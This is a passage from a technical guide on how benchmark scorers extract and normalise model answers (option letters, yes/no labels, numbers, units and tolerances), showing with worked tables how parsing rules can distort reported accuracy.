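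Nowak and colleagues show a case of mislabelling, a school science question on which Gemma-3-12B chose a letter that didn't fit its reasoning but gave the right answer when asked for the option text. One example can't establish how common this is. If the format instruction asks for a letter, it seems reasonable to score the letter, as an examiner would on a paper answer sheet. But the scorer could easily compare the two parts of the answer and count the disagreements, which would indicate how much of a low score comes from labelling.

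An answer that names two letters, such as "B or C", is read as B under a first-match rule and C under a last-match rule, so a model that hedges gets the point whenever the correct option is in the position the rule picks. *DISSECT* counts contradictory answers as wrong, which is sensible when each question has one answer. But its rule of taking the first letter works against this, because a program that stops at the first letter won't detect a second. The scorer has to find every letter in the final answer before choosing one. It must also distinguish indecision from correction, since "B, no, C" is an answer of C.

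### Article removal and option A

The SQuAD normaliser was written for phrases, and it treats the letter A as an article. Its effect on multiple-choice answers depends on which option is correct:

| Extracted answer | Lower case, no punctuation | Articles removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | (empty) | Matches gold "A", which is now empty too |
| (nothing found) | (empty) | (empty) | Also matches gold "A" |
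| A, C | a c | c | Matches gold "C" |
| A. Copper | a copper | copper | Matches gold "Copper" |
| B. Zinc | b zinc | b zinc | Doesn't match gold "Zinc" |

A correct "A" is still marked correct, so the bug is easy to miss when someone tests the scorer on good answers. But if the scorer stores a failed extraction as an empty string, it counts every failure as correct on questions whose gold answer is A. On a four-option test with an evenly spread answer key, a model that returned nothing would score 25%. The last two rows show a different error. If the gold answer is option text, a model that writes both the label and the text gets credit when the correct option is A but not when it is any other option.

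The same rule causes the "vitamin A" problem in *IndoNutriQA*, whose answers are free text. Although 67 of the 911 gold answers contain a standalone "a", the rule probably has little effect on the benchmark's published exact-match scores. The gold answers have a median length of 30 words, so few responses match them anyway, and the best model matched only 16.79% of the 137 test answers. *IndoNutriQA* also reports essentially no effect on its measure of shared words, because the rule changes the response and the gold answer alike. The rule would do more harm in a multiple-choice test on vitamins, where the answer might be only two words long.

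The simplest remedy is to choose the normaliser by question type. *EffGen* does this, removing articles from short answers but not from option letters.

### One response, four scorers

Suppose the question is "A lack of which vitamin causes scurvy?" The options are A) vitamin D, B) vitamin C, C) vitamin A and D) vitamin K, so the gold answer is B. The model replies, "A poor diet can cause scurvy, and the answer is vitamin C."

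| Scorer | What it finds | Option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict letter after "answer is" | No letter | None | 0 |
| First isolated letter | "A" in "A poor diet" | A | 0 |
| Last isolated letter | "C" in "vitamin C" | C | 0 |
| Option text | "vitamin C" | B | 1 |

The answer is right, but three of the four scorers reject it, each with a different result. MMLU-Pro's cascade, cut down to four letters, would fall back to the last isolated letter and return C. However, the option-text scorer isn't better in general. If the model had written "The answer is (B)", that scorer would have found nothing, while the other three would have returned B.

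### How much help the scorer may give

The scurvy response broke the format instruction, and whether it still deserves a point depends on what the benchmark is for. If another program will use the model's output, following the format is part of the task. If the aim is to measure medical knowledge, rejecting "vitamin C" measures the wrong thing. In either case, whoever publishes the score should say which rule they applied.

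A useful test for assigning an option is whether a careful reader, seeing the response and the options but not the gold answer, would agree that the model chose it. Deleting asterisks clearly meets this test, as does mapping an option's exact text to its letter, provided that no two options share the text. Picking the option most similar to the response is more doubtful, because a similarity scorer without a minimum threshold always returns an option. It does so even if the response ends "There is not enough information to decide", and the option it returns will sometimes be the gold answer.

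A language model used for extraction can also supply an answer that the response never gave. When Kang and colleagues' pattern fails, they have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read the response and name the letter, converting option text to a letter where necessary. For multiple-choice questions they give it the options but not the question, which makes it harder for the extractor to solve the problem itself. But the prompt requires a letter from A to J, with no way to report that there is no answer. Their prompt for mathematics problems does allow this. If the multiple-choice prompt did too, the extractor could report when a response stops before reaching an answer.

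The scorer should never use the gold answer to decide how many attempts to make at finding the model's answer. The example command in TIGER-AI-Lab's notes includes a setting, with a value of 2, that retries questions the model got wrong. The notes recommend this setting for testing and for hallucinations. If two retries counted towards a final score, the score from random guessing among ten options would rise from 10% to 27.1%, because each question would get three chances.

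The set of patterns still needs a limit, because each new pattern can recover a correct answer that the others missed or extract one that the response never gave. A quick check is to run the scorer on responses that contain no answer, such as refusals or text about another subject, and count how many it converts to options. The share marked correct estimates the scorer's false-positive rate on responses of that kind.

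## Yes/no and true/false answers

Even with only two possible answers to a yes/no question, a scorer can extract the wrong one, because the labels are ordinary words that also appear in responses for other reasons. One label is correct for at least half of the questions, so a scorer that picks labels arbitrarily can still award many points.

### Four rules for finding the label

The strictest rule accepts a response only if the entire response is a label. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models detect when formal mathematics departs from its intended meaning, uses this rule for one of its two prompt formats. The scorer trims white space, ignores case and accepts only "aligned" or "misaligned".

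Other scorers use the first word of the response. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with a grammar task, checks whether the response begins with "yes" or "no". *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) also compares the first word, on questions about whether two Indian financial rules contradict each other.

*PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, looks for "Final Answer:" followed by "True" or "False". If that is missing, it takes the last standalone "true" or "false" in the response. *ScopeBench* (2026), on cultural norms, reads an "Answer:" field and falls back on a keyword search of the response.

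The table shows the results of applying these rules to five invented responses. All the rules ignore case and treat "true" as yes and "false" as no. The last rule is a plain substring search that looks for "no" or "false" before it looks for "yes" or "true".

| Response | A reader's verdict | Whole response | First word | Last label word | Substring anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, but only if the tank is sealed." | Yes, conditionally | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
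| "No doubt it is true." | Yes | None | No | Yes | No |
| "It is not false." | Yes | None | None | No | No |
| "Is the claim true or false? True." | Yes | None | None | Yes | No |
| "I don't know." | No answer | None | None | None | No |

The whole-response rule rejects all five responses, so it never reads one as the wrong label. The substring search gets four of the five wrong, partly because it finds "no" inside "know" and "not". Requiring a word boundary on each side of the label fixes only the refusal, because "No", "false" and "true" are whole words in the other rows.

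*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) ran BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, with prompts that allow the answers YES, NO or "I don't know". A substring search that ignores case would score "I don't know" as NO, because "know" contains "no".

Other pairs of labels have the same problem, because "misaligned" contains "aligned" and "incorrect" contains "correct". *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, has a fallback that takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" in the text and ignores "correct" when "in" comes directly before it. The fallback would still treat "not correct" as "correct".

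How often responses begin with yes or no depends on the model and the prompt. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for opinions in the style of a casual friend, and 67% of its responses began with yes or no. For the rest, the parser looked for a label early in the first three sentences, then for phrases such as "I agree". Negations affected about 0.2% of all trials before a fix. About 2% of the responses matched by pattern opened with one view and argued for the other, and no choice of pattern can settle which label these should get.

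### When a response contains both labels

As with option letters, the order of a scorer's checks can decide which label counts when a response contains both. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation shifts a model's next verdict. Its first parser had 12 patterns for "no" and 10 for "yes". The "no" patterns were broader (the word "avoid" was enough) and the parser tried them first, so it labelled mixed or hedged responses as "no".

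Temkit then wrote a parser that counts matches for both sides and returns no label for a tie. On the same stored responses, 1,643 labels changed from "no" to "yes", 325 from unreadable to "yes" and 366 from "no" to unreadable. In total, about 3% of the 75,898 responses in the comparison changed label. The measured effect of conversation history grew from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations, and in content moderation from 0.07 to 0.12. The old parser had understated the effect because it missed "yes" answers more often in the baseline, where the model had no earlier verdicts to follow.

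In the final dataset, 7.09% of responses remained unreadable, ranging from 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. Many were conditional, like "This depends on...". When Temkit gave every unreadable response whichever label would most weaken the effect, the effect shrank to 0.025 standard deviations. With the opposite labels, it rose to 0.32. The effect had the same direction in both cases, but its size depends heavily on what the unreadable responses meant.

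*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts any response with more than one extracted answer as wrong. This avoids choosing between labels, so the rule can't favour either one.

### Unfinished reasoning read as a verdict

A rule that takes the last label as the answer can misread a response cut off at its token limit, because the last "true" or "false" may come from the middle of its reasoning.

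Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, measured this on 347 theorems, all of them true. They trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false statements and wanted to know whether it could still recognise true ones. Their original scorer fell back on the last bare "true" or "false" anywhere in the response. A stricter rule gave credit only when the model committed to an answer:

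| Model | Training-style prompt: strict | Training-style prompt: last word | True/false prompt: strict | True/false prompt: last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 86% | 36% | 71% |
| After imitation training | 0% | 0% | 21% | 23% |
| After reinforcement learning, partial credit | 34% | 37% | 73% | 76% |
| After reinforcement learning, no partial credit | 65% | 69% | 84% | 84% |

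On the training-style prompt, the choice of scoring rule determines whether reinforcement learning appears to have improved the original model or made it worse. The trained models mostly wrote the answer in the required form, so their scores barely changed between rules. The original model reasoned at length and often ran out of tokens. Because every gold answer was "true", any stray "true" at the end of its reasoning earned a point.

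The strict scores also have a limitation. On the true/false prompt, Zouak and colleagues found that every response without a verdict was unfinished. The original model's 36% therefore depends both on what it could recognise and on whether it reached a verdict before the response ended.

Searching only the answer section of a response helps. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) does this for a true/false logic dataset, taking the last standalone label in that section when it finds no explicit "label:" phrase.

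### Synonyms and reversed labels

A scorer may also map other words to the two labels, so that "true", "correct" and "1" all count as yes. *PetriBench* doesn't, so it would treat a reply of "yes" to a true/false question as an extraction failure. The digit is the riskiest of the three, because a scorer that reads the first token of "1. No, the valve is closed" would record a yes.

Whether a synonym can safely be mapped to a label also depends on the question. If the prompt asks "Is this statement false?", a reply of "Correct" means the statement is false. A scorer that maps "correct" to "true" and compares it with the statement's truth value records the opposite of what the model answered.

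A mismatch between the prompt and the stored labels can reverse the scoring of a whole benchmark. Suppose a dataset stores 1 for "the summary contains an error", while the prompt asks "Is the summary accurate?" If the scorer maps yes to 1, it marks every correct answer wrong and every readable wrong answer correct. A model with 80 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 5 unreadable ones would score 15%. On a balanced test, a score that far below 50% is a reason to check the mapping. The bug is hard to notice when a model performs near chance, because a score of 52% becomes 48%.

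*LeanReviewBench* has to do this kind of translation. Its second prompt format requires a field that labels an assistant "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the scorer maps those to "aligned" and "misaligned". The paper publishes the mapping, so readers can check which label maps to which.

Models can reverse the verdict themselves. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists several replies in which the model reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim but put "SUPPORTED" in the verdict field. In one of them, the claim was a negated statement. A better matching pattern wouldn't fix these errors, because the scorer already reads the field correctly.

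### The default-label error

Some scoring programs can store only "yes" or "no", so they record any answer they can't parse as one of the two. If 70% of the gold answers are "no" and the program records every unparseable answer as "no", a model that never gives a parseable answer scores 70%.

Partial failure can also raise a score. If a model is right on 60% of its readable responses, and 40% of its responses are unreadable and spread evenly over the questions, a default answer that is correct for 70% of the questions gives it a score of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 70%, or 64%. Counting the unreadable responses as wrong would give 36%. With the default, the score would rise further if more of the responses were unreadable.

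POPE is a benchmark that asks models whether a given object appears in an image. One scoring script in circulation for it keeps only the first sentence of the response and records "no" if that sentence contains the word "No", "no" or "not". It records everything else as "yes", including a blank response, "I can't see the image" and "NO" in capitals. *RePOPE* (2025), an audit of POPE's gold answers, reports that each version of the benchmark has 1,500 questions with the answer yes and 1,500 with the answer no. With this script, a model that returned nothing would therefore get 50%.

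Parsing failures are often uneven, which makes it riskier to assign them a default label. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) altered Spanish claims and asked models whether they were true. On 717 true claims that the alteration had made false, the untrained model gave no parseable answer in 75.6% of cases. Its accuracy was 73.71% on the parseable answers and 17.99% with failures counted as wrong. If the scorer had recorded failures as "false", the same responses would have scored about 93.6%, close to the fine-tuned model's 97.1%.

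There may also be no neutral default label for answers that lack a verdict. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) had three models judge about 5,200 analyses of computer code that lacked a verdict line. Depending on the judge, they labelled 44% to 57% of the analyses "vulnerable" and 43% to 55% "not vulnerable", so either default would have contradicted the judges on roughly half of them.

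The remedy is to store a third value for responses that can't be read as yes or no. *ScopeBench* records a response as UNKNOWN if it is still unreadable after a second parse and a second request to the model. Seventeen of its 21 models had no UNKNOWN responses, so the extra category made no difference to their results.

### Figures that expose a wrong label

Accuracy alone can't reveal a default. Four other figures help:

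| Figure | A model that never gives a readable answer, stored as "no" | A model that really answers "no" every time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with 70% of gold answers "no" | 70% | 70% |
| Share of yes answers | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on gold yes / gold no | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Failure rate | 100% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. It reveals a problem in both columns, but only the failure rate distinguishes a broken scorer from a biased model. The scorer has to count failures before it fills in a label.

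Correcting for class balance can change how systems rank. *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (2026) tested systems that decide whether a bank should accept trade documents. Its counts imply that acceptance was right in 281 of 345 cases, so always accepting would score 81.4%. A system that put the question directly to a model got 244 cases right (70.7%), and a fine-tuned one got 197 (57.1%). The fine-tuned system led in balanced accuracy with 64.01%, while the direct one scored below 50%. In Pall's contradiction task, 53 of 62 gold answers are "no", so always answering "no" would score 85.5%, more than two of the twelve models scored.

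F1, the usual score on POPE, can also hide a shift towards one label. It combines precision, the share of a model's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of gold-yes questions that the model answers yes. A model that answers yes to every POPE question gets an F1 of 66.7%, while one that always answers no gets zero, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

### What the measured cases show

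The clearest measurement comes from Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*. They used a form of log-probability scoring on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. One version of the scorer compared the tokens for lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space. The model always began with a capital letter and a leading space, and those are different tokens. In 9,000 questions it never wrote either of the two that the scorer compared. A corrected version compared eight tokens, including the ones that the model did write. On the 3,000 questions of POPE's hardest version, the results were:

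| | Two tokens | Eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 76.0% | 45.2% |
| Precision | 63.1% | 86.6% |
| Recall | 95.9% | 78.3% |
| F1 | 76.1% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 83.1% |

The faulty version read 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as yes. This made 660 correct answers wrong and 264 wrong answers correct, so accuracy fell by 13.2 points. F1 fell by only 6.1 points because the extra yes answers also raised recall. The fault is easy to spot from the share of yes answers, since half of the gold answers are yes.

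Five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed report improvements of less than 6.1 points on this version of POPE, and none explains how the answers were read. Any of those improvements could still be real, because parsing the generated text would have avoided this bug, and using the same faulty reading throughout might still have revealed a real gain.

Parsing text isn't always safer. Another model, InstructBLIP, produced text that didn't begin with the answer, and searching it for the first "yes" or "no" gave an F1 of 66.7% on all three versions of POPE, the same score as answering "yes" to every question. Reading the right tokens gave 81.8% to 88.2%.

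A similar fault affects true/false confidence scores on text questions. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software library that reads the probability of "True" at a position where the model writes something else. For three Qwen3 models on MMLU questions, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" at that position was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The resulting score distinguished the models' correct answers from their wrong ones no better than chance.

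Parsing seems to matter much less when models state a clear verdict. In the code-vulnerability study, the score was the share of function pairs judged correctly, and replacing the parser with a model judge changed the median score by only 0.001. The exceptions were models whose verdict line contradicted their analysis and three output formats that the parser couldn't read. For those formats, a judge or a more tolerant parser changed the score by 0.03 to 0.10.

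There is little evidence on parsing error alone for the standard yes/no text benchmarks. Many papers report accuracy on BoolQ, on StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps) and on the yes/no tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, but it is hard to find one that rescores the same responses with different yes/no rules. Even the comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, which covers 36 models and 15 tasks, includes no dedicated yes/no benchmark. The POPE results show that a bad rule can lower accuracy by 13 points, but they don't show how often published BoolQ scores contain such an error.

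## Numeric answers: separators, units, percentages, rounding and tolerance

A worked solution contains many numbers, so a scorer first has to extract the final answer. It then has to check whether that number equals the gold answer, even if one is written as 1250 and the other as 1,250, 1250.00 or $1,250. Each step can change a score by several points.

### Strict and flexible extraction on GSM8K

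The gold solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the answer, as in "#### 72", and prompts often teach models to do the same. The strict rule takes the number after "####". The flexible rule takes the last number in the text. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, includes both:

| | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | `#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)` | `(\-?[0-9\.\,]+)` |
| Match it takes | The last one | The last one that isn't a lone full stop |
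| Clean-up | Deletes commas and dollar signs | None |

The patterns match an optional minus sign and then any run of digits, full stops and commas. The developers of Oumi, another training toolkit, adapted nearly the same code from a third library, verl, so its quirks probably affect several tools. Applied to some invented responses, the code gives:

| Response | Gold | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
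| "The total is 48, which leaves 2 spare" | 48 | Nothing | 2 |
| "#### 48", then "Confidence: 95%" | 48 | 48 | 95 |
| "#### $48" | 48 | Nothing | 48 |
| "#### 48." | 48 | 48. | 48. |
| "The total is 1,250" | 1250 | Nothing | 1,250 |
| "48 apples, as required" | 48 | Nothing | A comma |

All six responses are correct, but each rule marks only one of them as correct. In the fourth row both rules keep the full stop, so the answer doesn't match. In the last row the flexible rule returns the comma after "apples", because its pattern accepts a comma on its own and the code discards only lone full stops. The strict branch deletes dollar signs, but this has no effect because its pattern has already failed on any answer that starts with one.

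XTuner also searches only the last 300 characters, so it misses a marked answer followed by a long explanation. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a scorer that looks for a boxed answer and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the final 160 characters.

The word "strict" can refer to different rules. *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026) describes the official GSM8K scorer, which takes the answer after the first "####", whereas XTuner uses the last. They can extract different answers when a model answers the question and then writes and solves a new problem. In one of the GSM8K configurations of lm-evaluation-harness, "strict" means a number after the words "The answer is". *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied this rule to three versions of a model, and the rule found no answer in 227 to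 266 test responses per version. The flexible rule failed on at most one response, since almost any solution to a mathematics problem contains a number.

Scores can also change with the version of the evaluation harness. In *GSM8K*, a discussion thread about Hugging Face's leaderboard, DavidGF asked which rule the leaderboard used, because a model's score there was very different from its score in a local run. Repeating the test with the leaderboard's version of the harness gave a significantly lower score. A maintainer replied that this version was a year old and had different normalisation and stop tokens.

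### When the two rules disagree

Verma saved one set of responses from Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and scored it with three different extraction rules. The last-number rule gave 90.37% and the "####" rule 87.87%. A third rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign before falling back on the last number. It gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Verma didn't compare the extracted answers with hand labels, so the highest score is not necessarily the most accurate.

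Either rule can give the lower score. *zip2zip++* (2026), a study of token compression, reports that Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% under the strict rule and 75% under the flexible one, mostly because it didn't reproduce the marker. A 14-billion-parameter model in the same study ran on into a new problem in 275 of its 1,319 responses. It scored 66% under the strict rule and 49% under the flexible one, which takes the last number in the response.

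In *vSkipper* (2026), the choice of rule reverses the conclusion. The study compares Llama-3-8B with a version trained to skip some of its layers, and asks how much accuracy the skipping costs. On 1,319 questions, the rules failed on different models:

| | Standard model | Layer-skipping model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule can't read the answer | 271 | 121 |
| Flexible rule reads the wrong number | 0 | 38 |
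| Change in accuracy, strict | | +5.31 points |
| Change in accuracy, flexible | | −5.53 points |

The standard model often wrote answers like "#### $21", which the strict rule rejects. The layer-skipping model sometimes added a confidence figure after its answer, and the flexible rule extracted that figure instead. These unequal error rates, an example of the problem described in the arithmetic of rankings, produced a swing of almost 11 points.

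Both studies settled on a combined rule that uses the marked number where there is one and the last number otherwise. Under this rule, layer skipping lowered the score by 3.26 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model in *zip2zip++* scored 70%. The combined rule still picks the wrong number when an unmarked answer is followed by another number. It also uses the marked number when that number is wrong, though in *vSkipper* the flexible rule would have corrected at most 0.61% of the responses from which the strict rule could extract an answer.

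*What Broke & Why* recommends using no fallback in training. In reinforcement learning the score is the model's reward, so a fallback that happens to find the right number in the working teaches the model that it needn't state an answer. Counting the response as unparseable also teaches the format. According to a comment in XTuner's code, the strict rule "also tests the formatting of the model". The combined rule seems better for measuring mathematical ability.

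The *LFM2 Technical Report* scores GSM8K even more loosely, by substring match, citing Gemma 3 models' poor results under strict scoring. If the gold answer is 5, a substring match also accepts 15 and 250. The report uses strict matching for GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, so its scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) counts a response as correct if the gold answer appears anywhere in it. One of its problems is the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The gold answer is $0.05, but a response that mentions $0.05, rejects it and concludes $0.10 would also be marked correct. The prompt asks for the number alone, which makes this error less likely if models follow the instruction. The second extractor in *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ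 Cache Quantization* avoids the error by collecting every number that the response asserts as the answer, leaving the question unresolved if they conflict, and only then using the gold answer.

### Cleaning up a number

Most scorers normalise the extracted number before comparing it. *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) has a typical list: it removes commas, white space, units and formatting wrappers. Each step fixes one mismatch and can introduce another:

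| Step | Match it allows | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delete commas | 1,250 and 1250 | "2,5", which is two and a half in much of Europe, becomes 25 |
| Delete trailing zeros | 12.0 and 12 | 120 becomes 12 if the code doesn't check for a decimal point |
| Delete leading zeros | 073 and 73 | Two different product codes match |
| Delete currency signs | $21 and 21 | €21 matches $21 |
| Delete units | 42 dollars and 42 | 3 hours matches 3 minutes |
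| Delete percent signs | 25% and 25 | 25% doesn't match 0.25 |
| Work out fractions | 1/2 and 0.5 | "2 1/2" becomes 21/2 if the code has already deleted spaces |
| Expand scientific notation | 3.2e5 and 320000 | "3.2 × 10^5" needs a pattern of its own |

Whether a normalisation step is safe depends on the benchmark. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ignores leading zeros on AIME, a mathematics competition. This is safe because AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ignoring leading zeros cannot make two different answers match.

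Converting both sides to numbers makes some of these steps unnecessary, since 12 and 12.0 are the same number. *What Broke & Why* recommends a library, Math-Verify, that also recognises 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Hugging Face has used the same library to re-evaluate a leaderboard. No library can repair a bad extraction, such as when the scorer takes only the last number in "1/2" and so compares 2 instead of 1/2.

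Scoring a percentage requires the question as well as the answer. Suppose the question is "What percentage of the marbles are red?" and the gold answer is 25. A scorer that deletes the percent sign accepts "25%" and rejects "0.25". A scorer that converts percentages to decimals turns "25%" into 0.25 and rejects it, unless it also converts the gold answer. A scorer that accepts any answer off by a factor of 100 would accept both "25%" and "0.25", but also "0.25%", which is wrong. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) uses a scorer that takes account of the form the question asks for, including percentages and angle units. This takes more work because someone has to record the requested form for each question.

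### Options that delete too much

General-purpose tools offer normalisation as a set of switches. Hugging Face's *Exact Match* has four, all off by default: ignore case, ignore punctuation, ignore numbers, and a list of patterns to delete before anything else. As in the SQuAD normaliser, deleting punctuation removes decimal points, minus signs and slashes, so the second switch changes the value of numbers:

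| Written | After deleting punctuation |
|---|---|
| -5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 15 |
| 12.0 | 120 |
| 3/4 | 34 |
| $1,250 | 1250 |

The last row shows why somemight turn the switch on. But with it on, a response of 5 is marked correct for a gold answer of -5, and a response of 12.0 is marked wrong for 12 but correct for 120.

The switch for ignoring numbers is worse because it deletes every digit. 12 and 97 both become empty strings and match, so a model could score 100% on a test of whole numbers by answering 1 every time. The documentation says this switch removes punctuation, apparently because someone copied the line above it. A user who trusted that description could turn the switch on for a mathematics test without realising the problem, although a perfect score would reveal it.

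The manual of lm-evaluation-harness shows a safer set-up. Its example leaves punctuation alone and deletes only commas and dollar signs, using the list of patterns. "$1,250" then matches "1250", and -5 and 1.5 keep their values. Since the comparison is still between strings, 12.0 doesn't match 12. (A bug in how a scorer handled numbers also distorted leaderboard results on DROP, a reading benchmark.)

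### A parser that assumed English numbers

Deleting commas is safe only where commas separate thousands. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) measured what happens where they don't, using MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that translators put into ten other languages. Because the problems are the same, researchers take a lower score in French than in English as a sign that the model reasons less well in French.

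The team ran 11 models once each with the prompt and parser from Kaggle, a site that hosts benchmarks. The prompt requires a whole number after the word "Answer" or its translation. The parser discards everything up to that word, deletes commas and takes the last match of `\d+\.?\d*` (digits, an optional full stop and any further digits). It then removes zeros after a decimal point.

A French response may write two thousand as "2.000", which this parser reads as two and shortens to "2". If the model writes "2 000", with a space, the parser returns "000". The pattern also doesn't match minus signs, so "-5" becomes "5". In Bengali, some models answered in Bengali digits, which don't match the digits 0 to 9 in the gold answer when the two are compared as text.

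The translations had faults too. A question about girls who are not in the girl scouts had lost its "not" in German, and one that said "Tuesday" in English said "Thursday". Peter and colleagues corrected the questions, wrote a new parser and tested each change with and without the other. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model and language | Original | New parser only | Corrected questions only | Both |
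|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4 | 91.2 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |

GPT-5 originally scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. Both corrections together reduced the gap to 1.2 points, or three questions. Reading the digits correctly was enough to raise Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali by 41.2 points.

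The old parser distorted scores in only a few languages. On the original questions, switching to the new parser changed no model's score in German, Russian, Thai or Chinese, and GPT-5's English score stayed at 97.6%. The German improvement therefore came entirely from better questions. When a parser's error rate is near zero in English but large in French or Bengali, the resulting gap in scores looks just like a difference in ability.

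In French, the two corrections together raised GPT-5's score by roughly the sum of their separate gains. In Bengali, each correction alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.2 points, but the two together raised it by 8.4. The models generated new answers to the reworded questions and may have used Bengali digits more often in them. That would explain both the larger combined gain and the slight fall in Gemma's score when only the questions changed.

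The new parser isn't a general solution, and Peter and colleagues say so. It takes the last number in the whole response, drops a final ",00" or ".00" and then deletes every comma, full stop and space. This turns 1.5 into 15 and 12.0 into 120. Even "72.00." at the end of a sentence becomes 7200, because the parser doesn't drop the ".00" when another full stop follows it. The parser works on MGSM because every gold answer is a whole number and the prompt asks for one. On a benchmark with decimal answers, it would do more harm than the parser it replaced.

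### When the unit is part of the answer

If a question asks "How many minutes?", the unit is already clear, so "95", "95 minutes" and "95 min" should all count as correct. The scorer in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* ignores units by comparing the first number in the response's last box with the first number in the gold answer, so 336 matches a gold answer of 336°. However, this method would read a boxed "2^8" as 2.

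A scorer that deletes units can make mistakes when the response uses a different unit from the gold answer. If the gold answer is 120 minutes, it rejects "2 hours" and accepts "120 hours". To score both correctly, it has to recognise the unit and convert. The extractor in *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* accepts a number followed by a unit from a list, but doesn't check that it is the right unit.

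Some questions don't specify the unit of the answer. One MGSM problem gives Billy 60 potatoes, each of which takes a minute and a half to peel and five seconds to cut, and asks how long the job will take. The answers 95 minutes, 5,700 seconds, and 1 hour and 35 minutes are all correct. If the gold answer is 95, a scorer that takes the last number in the response would mark 5,700 seconds wrong and read 1 hour and 35 minutes as 35. Peter and colleagues list this question as ambiguous. They reworded 22 of the 250 English questions, some of them to name the unit, which is usually easier than making a scorer convert units.

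Ambiguity about percentages is harder to see. Another problem asks how much more likely one event is than another, "expressed as a percentage", when the probabilities are 50% and 25%. The gold answer is 25, the difference in percentage points, but the first event is also 100% more likely than the second. No normalisation rule can reconcile these answers, because they are different numbers.

### Absolute, relative and rounding tolerance

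Decimal answers rarely match digit for digit, because models round at different points. Scorers therefore accept answers that are close enough. Call the response x and the gold answer g. An absolute tolerance ε accepts x if |x − g| ≤ ε. A relative tolerance r accepts it if |x − g| ≤ r|g|, so the margin grows with the gold answer. A scorer can also round both numbers and require them to be equal. The results can differ widely:

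| Gold | Response | Absolute, 0.01 | Relative, 1% | Equal to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6667 | 0.67 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.005 | 0 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 0 | 0.001 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 0.3349 | 0.3351 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 1,234,567.89 | 1,234,568 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 1945 | 1930 | Reject | Accept | Reject |

An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is far too loose for small quantities, since it accepts 0 for a probability of 0.005, and too strict for large ones, since it rejects an answer rounded to the nearest whole number. A relative tolerance handles both, but it allows no error when the gold answer is 0. It is also unsuitable for years, because 1% of 1945 is more than 19, so any year from 1926 to 1964 would be accepted as the end of the Second World War.

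Rounding numbers before comparing them puts an arbitrary boundary between close values. To two decimals, 0.3349 becomes 0.33 and 0.3351 becomes 0.34, so they don't match even though they differ by only 0.0002. But 0.3251 also becomes 0.33, so it matches 0.3349 despite being almost 0.01 away.

No single tolerance suits all these questions, so the better scorers set it by type of answer. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) requires exact values for years and counts, and allows a small tolerance for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests what models remember from playing games, also compares whole numbers exactly and decimals with rounding or a relative tolerance. Many of its questions ask for counts, such as how many swords the player had at step 120, and an answer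 that is off by one is wrong.

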